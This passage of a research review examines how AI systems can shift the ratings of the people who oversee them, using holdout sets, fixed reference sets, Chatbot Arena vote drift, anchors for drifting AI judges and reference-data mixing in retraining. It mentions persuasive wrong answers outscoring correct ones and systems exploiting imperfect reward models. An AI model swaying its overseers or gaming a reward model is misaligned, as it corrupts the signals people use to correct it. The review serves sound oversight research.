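The average correction shrinks the scores, but the wrong answer still scores highest. Correcting each answer separately would work, but it requires ratings of each answer from evaluators who have not seen the system, and developers who have those ratings could just train on them instead.

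Medical researchers have developed a detailed argument for training on unexposed data. When doctors act on a risk score, the patients it flags get treatment and fall ill less often, so a score refitted to those patients underestimates the risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose treating a random set of patients without using the score and fitting the next version only to them. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that for a population of $N$ patients, the total cost of this approach grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$. If a hospital never updates the score, or updates it on patients whose care it influenced, the cost grows at least in proportion to $N$.

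The holdout can be small. For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, they estimate that the best size is about 10,300 out of 400,000 pregnancies over five years, or 2.6 percent. They also warn that it isn't enough to use patients who got a score but no treatment. The equivalent mistake in oversight would be to rely on experienced overseers who say the system hasn't influenced them, since participants in the dots experiment misjudged such influence on themselves.

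They also warn that staff may learn how the score behaves and apply what they learned to patients without one. They suggest either having separate staff for the holdout or giving every patient a score, uninformative for those in the holdout, so that staff can't tell which patients are in it.

Training on unexposed ratings is harder in oversight than in the pre-eclampsia example, because evaluators become exposed to the system as they rate it. If a round of retraining needs 10,000 ratings and each person can give 20 before being replaced, the company must find 500 new people every round, compared with the 57 needed to measure a gap of 0.1 in the earlier calculation. Newcomers' ratings also reflect any biases they had before using the system, such as a preference for long answers, and newcomers may be fooled by tricks that experience would have taught them to spot.

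A reward model trained this way will look worse in the company's own tests, too. In the running example, it gives the answer the correct score, 0.4. Current users, whom the system still influences, rate that answer 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so a check against their ratings shows an error of 0.2. A model refitted to those ratings would eventually score the answer 0.8 and show no error on the same check. A team that judges its reward models by how well they predict current users' ratings would therefore pick the less accurate model.

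## Do fixed reference sets stop the drift?

A fixed reference set is a collection of answers, comparisons or labeled data that stays the same across rounds of retraining. Developers can use it to measure drift by having current overseers judge the old items again and seeing how far the ratings have moved. They can also mix the old items into each round's new training data. Re-judging works well against drift that affects all answers alike. Mixing works if developers use enough reference data, but the loop then settles near whatever those data contain, including their mistakes. The evidence comes from a large study of public votes, tests with AI judges, and proofs with small simulations. None of these studies retrained a system on the ratings of real overseers.

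### Unchanged models, harsher votes

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only votes comparing models that did not change, such as dated versions that companies publish as fixed.

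For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1 percent. Between May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

The estimated rise might have occurred because visitors asked harder questions, companies changed how they ran a model, or a new page design affected the votes. Chen and colleagues checked these explanations with 28 versions of the analysis, for example using only easy English prompts. The estimate was between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month in every version. The log has no prompt texts, so they could control for a prompt's language, length and difficulty but not its exact content.

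Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, so they must have picked up their higher standards outside the site. This suggests that people's standards followed the whole field of AI models, which was improving quickly, rather than any single system. Chen and colleagues can't prove that better models were the cause, because the average quality of the models on the site rose almost exactly in step with the calendar. Anything else that changed steadily would fit equally well. They also can't tell whether voters demanded more or became better at spotting flaws.

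Comparisons between answers were much more stable than absolute verdicts. Over seven months in 2024, voters who picked one answer picked the stronger model's 66.5 percent of the time, and that share had no trend (0.00 points a month). "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, but there were few votes then. These results are fairly reassuring for reward models trained on comparisons, and less so for those trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

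Pooling absolute ratings from different years can hide real progress. "Both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, yet the average August 2024 model would be expected to score about 78 percent against the average May 2023 model. A reward model fitted to both months' judgments of whether answers were acceptable could learn to rate the old answers as highly as the new ones.

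### Subtracting the drift

Suppose overseers reject 20 percent of a chatbot's answers in January and 24 percent in July, while their rejection rate for unchanged reference models rises from 17 to 26 percent. The chatbot's rejection rate has risen by 4 points, but the references' rate has risen by 9, so the chatbot has improved by 5 points relative to them.

Chen and colleagues tested this correction on the eighteen frozen models with enough votes. Before the correction, seventeen of them showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month, but three models kept a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend.

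The correction removes only drift that affects ratings of both the references and the system's new answers. Suppose overseers have come to like a chatbot's confident house style. They still rate a saved plain answer 0.5, but their rating of a saved answer in the house style has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. The chatbot's answers also got 0.5 at the start, and its newest ones get 0.65. The chatbot appears to have improved by 0.15 relative to the plain answer, but by only 0.05 relative to the answer in its own style. The reference set has to include the system's own earlier answers to detect this kind of influence. Even then, it shows that ratings have changed but not why.

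Developers can also keep the rater the same instead of the answers. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. One reviewer scored every batch, and a stricter one joined partway through. The stricter reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower, so the raw scores stopped rising when that reviewer joined. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers found that scores improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026.

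This adjustment assumes that each reviewer's standard stays fixed. The real improvement was larger than 0.53 if the first reviewer became stricter, as the Arena voters did, and smaller if the reviewer got used to the agent and became more lenient. The drop in support tickets about the interviews suggests that there was at least some improvement.

### Anchors for an AI judge

Companies also use AI models to judge a chatbot's answers, and a falling score may mean that either the chatbot or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two causes with 200 anchors, old items with fixed human labels. The judge scores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new answers. Because changes in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has to come from the judge.

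The method works like ten bets that the gap has changed, one for each direction of change on each of five rating scales. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and every anchor multiplies the stake by 1 plus the size of the bet times the change in the gap. The alarm goes off when any stake reaches 100.

If the judge's scores fall by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap falls by 0.05, because Li rescales it to half its size. With a bet of size 1, the stake then grows by a factor of 1.05 per anchor and reaches 100 after 95 anchors, ignoring random variation. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. For all ten bets together, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every anchor, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs in which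 nothing had changed.

A second monitor looks for falls in the chatbot's own scores. If both alarms go off and the judge's comes no more than a set number of answers after the chatbot's, the method blames the judge, because a changed judge also distorts the chatbot's scores. Li tested this by giving a real AI judge stricter instructions and allowing a delay of 300 answers. On ratings of an assistant's answers, the method blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs. On summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, it did so in all 120. (The chatbot had also got worse in half of these runs, but the method reports only the judge in such cases.)

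The anchors have to reveal a change in the judge before that change triggers the alarm for the chatbot. In another test, Li simulated a change in the judge, using only 50 anchors and checking one for every 20 answers. The method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

Human overseers could rate anchors in the same way, but each person should see an item only once because they may remember it. The method would show that overseers' standards had changed, but not whether the system caused the change.

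### Mixing reference ratings into training

Let λ be the influenced share, the fraction of training data that comes from the system or from people choosing among its outputs. Suppose the remaining ratings are fixed and come from people whom the system has never influenced. If uninfluenced people rate an answer $q$ and influenced overseers rate it $q+bs$, the average rating in the training data is

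$$(1-\lambda)\,q+\lambda\,(q+bs)=q+\lambda b s$$

The reference ratings therefore reduce the influence coefficient from $b$ to $\lambda b$. In the running example with $q=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, the stable score falls from 0.8 to 0.53 when half of the ratings are fixed. The sensitivity ε in the general convergence theorem likewise shrinks to λε.

With $b=1.5$, where retraining diverged, it now converges, but to 1.6, which is four times the true quality.

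Reference ratings can also restore the right ranking when some answers persuade more than others. The table uses the earlier example of a plain correct answer (signal 0.6, $b=0.1$) and a persuasive wrong one (signal 0.4, $b=0.6$).

| Influenced share λ | Stable score, plain correct answer | Stable score, persuasive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 80% | 0.652 | 0.769 |
| 60% | 0.638 | 0.625 |
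| 20% | 0.612 | 0.455 |
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The correct answer has the higher score when λ is below 62.5 percent. A penalty on large scores also restored this order, but it pulled both scores toward zero, while reference ratings pull each score toward its true value.

A fixed reference set works only if it includes ratings of both kinds of answer. If the system starts producing a new kind of persuasive answer after developers have fixed the set, λ for that kind is 100 percent.

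### How much reference data guarantees one outcome

Wei and colleagues modeled users whose preferences drift toward a system's output. In their model, a style with an early lead can become permanently dominant if there is no reference data. They prove that with enough reference data, the loop converges to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

In each round, the model trains on a fixed reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$ with weight $1-\lambda$ and on the outputs users picked with weight λ:

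$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\lambda\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which users' choices make output $x$ more or less common. (The paper writes η for λ.) To see why this helps, take two loops with different starting models and the same reference data. The reference part of their training data is identical, so the two new models can differ only in the part with weight λ. If λ is small enough, the loops get closer in every round and end at the same point. The proof requires

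$$\lambda\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where τ is how sharply users choose between outputs. $L_p$ limits how far a difference between two models carries over into what users pick, and $L_w$ does the same for a difference between users' preferences.

| Sharpness of choice τ | Influenced share must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.28% |
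| 5 | about one part in ten billion |

The condition is much stricter than necessary. At τ = 0, users pick at random, so any λ below 100 percent is enough, but the formula requires λ below 16.7 percent. Suppose the reference data in the earlier example of two styles with τ = 5 contain equal amounts of each. Calculating the equilibrium directly shows that an even split is the only outcome when λ is below about 44 percent. Above that, the style with the early lead stays ahead, but the reference data limit its lead. The leading style ends with 64 percent of the output at λ = 50 percent and 89 percent at λ = 80 percent.

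Wei and colleagues also found that the loop could stay balanced far outside the proven range. They repeated their image-generator experiment at τ = 5, adding real pictures spread evenly over the ten classes as reference data. With λ = 10 percent, the classes stayed close to balanced whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. With λ = 50 percent and an initial preference for airplanes, airplanes leveled off at about half the output. These runs have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because the simulated users' preferences drifted only slowly.

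The reference data limit the quality of the single outcome. In the two-style example, when 60 percent of the reference data are in the first style, that style's share of the outcome is 61 percent at λ = 10 percent, but 71 percent at λ = 40 percent. Users come to prefer the more common style and pick it more often, so an imbalance in the reference set grows.

### Choosing the cheapest reference data

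Since the reference data determine the outcome, Wei and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing them. Developers name the kinds of output they want to keep and set a minimum share for each. The algorithm tries many values of λ and, for each, finds the cheapest reference mix that meets the minimums even if users never pick those kinds of output.

In the test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8 percent of the generator's pictures. Reference pictures of these classes cost between 25 and 30 units each, while those of airplanes and cars cost 1. Users initially preferred airplanes.

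| Reference data | λ | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal numbers of all ten classes | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Algorithm's choice | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The algorithm met all four minimums for about a third less money than the equal mix that also met them. Both bought 400 pictures of each protected class per round, and the algorithm saved money by buying almost nothing else. Birds, cats, deer and dogs therefore had no reference data, so the method protects only the classes developers think to list.

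Reference data worked less well in a test with a small language model that wrote news items. The model had produced only about 37.5 percent of the predicted share of world news, so the researchers raised the algorithm's target from 15 to 40 percent. The model still reached only 14 percent, at a higher cost than an equal mix, which reached 12 percent.

In oversight, the protected kinds of response might be plain answers or admissions of uncertainty. A reward model needs examples of these even when users rarely choose them.

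### Fresh data and old data

Hardt derives simpler conditions for language models trained partly on text from earlier models. In each round, a share λ of the training data is text from the latest model, and the rest is fresh text from a fixed, high-quality source. The retrained model reproduces this mixture, so each round multiplies the model's distance from the fresh source by λ. With λ = 0.9, the distance falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 22 rounds.

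The fresh share can shrink over time as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite. A share of 10 percent divided by the round number is enough in principle, but the error shrinks very slowly. If developers halve the share each round, starting at 10 percent, the shares add up to only 20 percent, and the error never falls below about 81 percent of its starting value.

Keeping all old data slows the loop down much more, because the early errors stay in the pool and each new batch is a smaller part of it. If 10 percent of each round's additions are fresh, the error falls only roughly as $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. If the first data set was as large as one round's additions, about three quarters of the error remains after 22 rounds, and reducing it to a tenth would take more than ten billion rounds.

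Pooling old and new comparisons worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but their judge never changed, so the old comparisons were as sound as the new ones. With real overseers, the earliest ratings may be the least influenced by the AI, in which case keeping them would help. Whether to keep old data depends on which rounds contain the errors.

New ratings count as fresh in Hardt's sense only if they come from people whom the system hasn't influenced.

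### Freezing or refreshing

Developers could avoid using ratings the system has influenced by training one reward model and never updating it. But as the system learns to score highly, it writes answers that the frozen model scores inaccurately. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the scores given by a stronger one. The textbook recommends checking the final system against human judgments not used in training.

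Reward models also go out of date, as Meta's did with each new batch of comparisons. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences.

An intermediate method keeps the old comparisons but updates the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old answers that the current system would be likely to write. Refitting the reward model this way during training led to a higher final reward than standard training. Because the method uses no new labels, any further influence the system has on its overseers can't enter the feedback, but reweighting can't supply judgments about kinds of answers missing from the old data.

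For comparisons, the evidence favors refreshing the reward model over freezing it. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a frozen reward model could ruin a system in one round, while Arena voters' choices between answers showed no trend in 2024. But the Arena data cover only models that never changed, so we can't tell from them whether a system that retrains on comparisons would shift voters' choices. For absolute ratings, the Arena drift is large enough that developers should correct new ratings against reference items before combining them with old ones.

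People may also be right to raise their standards. If better answers are now available, they have good reason to reject an answer that would have pleased them a year ago. Suppose the appropriate rating for an answer has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3 without any influence from the system. A reward model that gets half of its ratings from the old set would score the answer 0.35, which is too high. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two measures, one by a fixed standard and one by the current standard. For tasks with right answers, the fixed standard should take precedence.

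Developers can also overfit a reference set by repeatedly choosing whichever version of a system does best on it. They will eventually favor versions that happen to suit those items, so they should keep some items out of both training and selection. The set doesn't have to be large. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites earlier work in which small, high-quality data sets often gave better results than large, stale ones.

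There is little evidence on how often developers should refresh a reference set. Zhang and Esposito estimate that an evaluation of their interviewing agent became uninformative after about five weeks, because by then untracked changes in the agent could have been as large as the biggest difference they had seen from a software update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes. Li recommends that people relabel the anchors periodically. Replacing a whole set at once would remove the link between the old standard and the new one, so it is safer to replace it in parts and have the same overseers judge old and new items in the same week.
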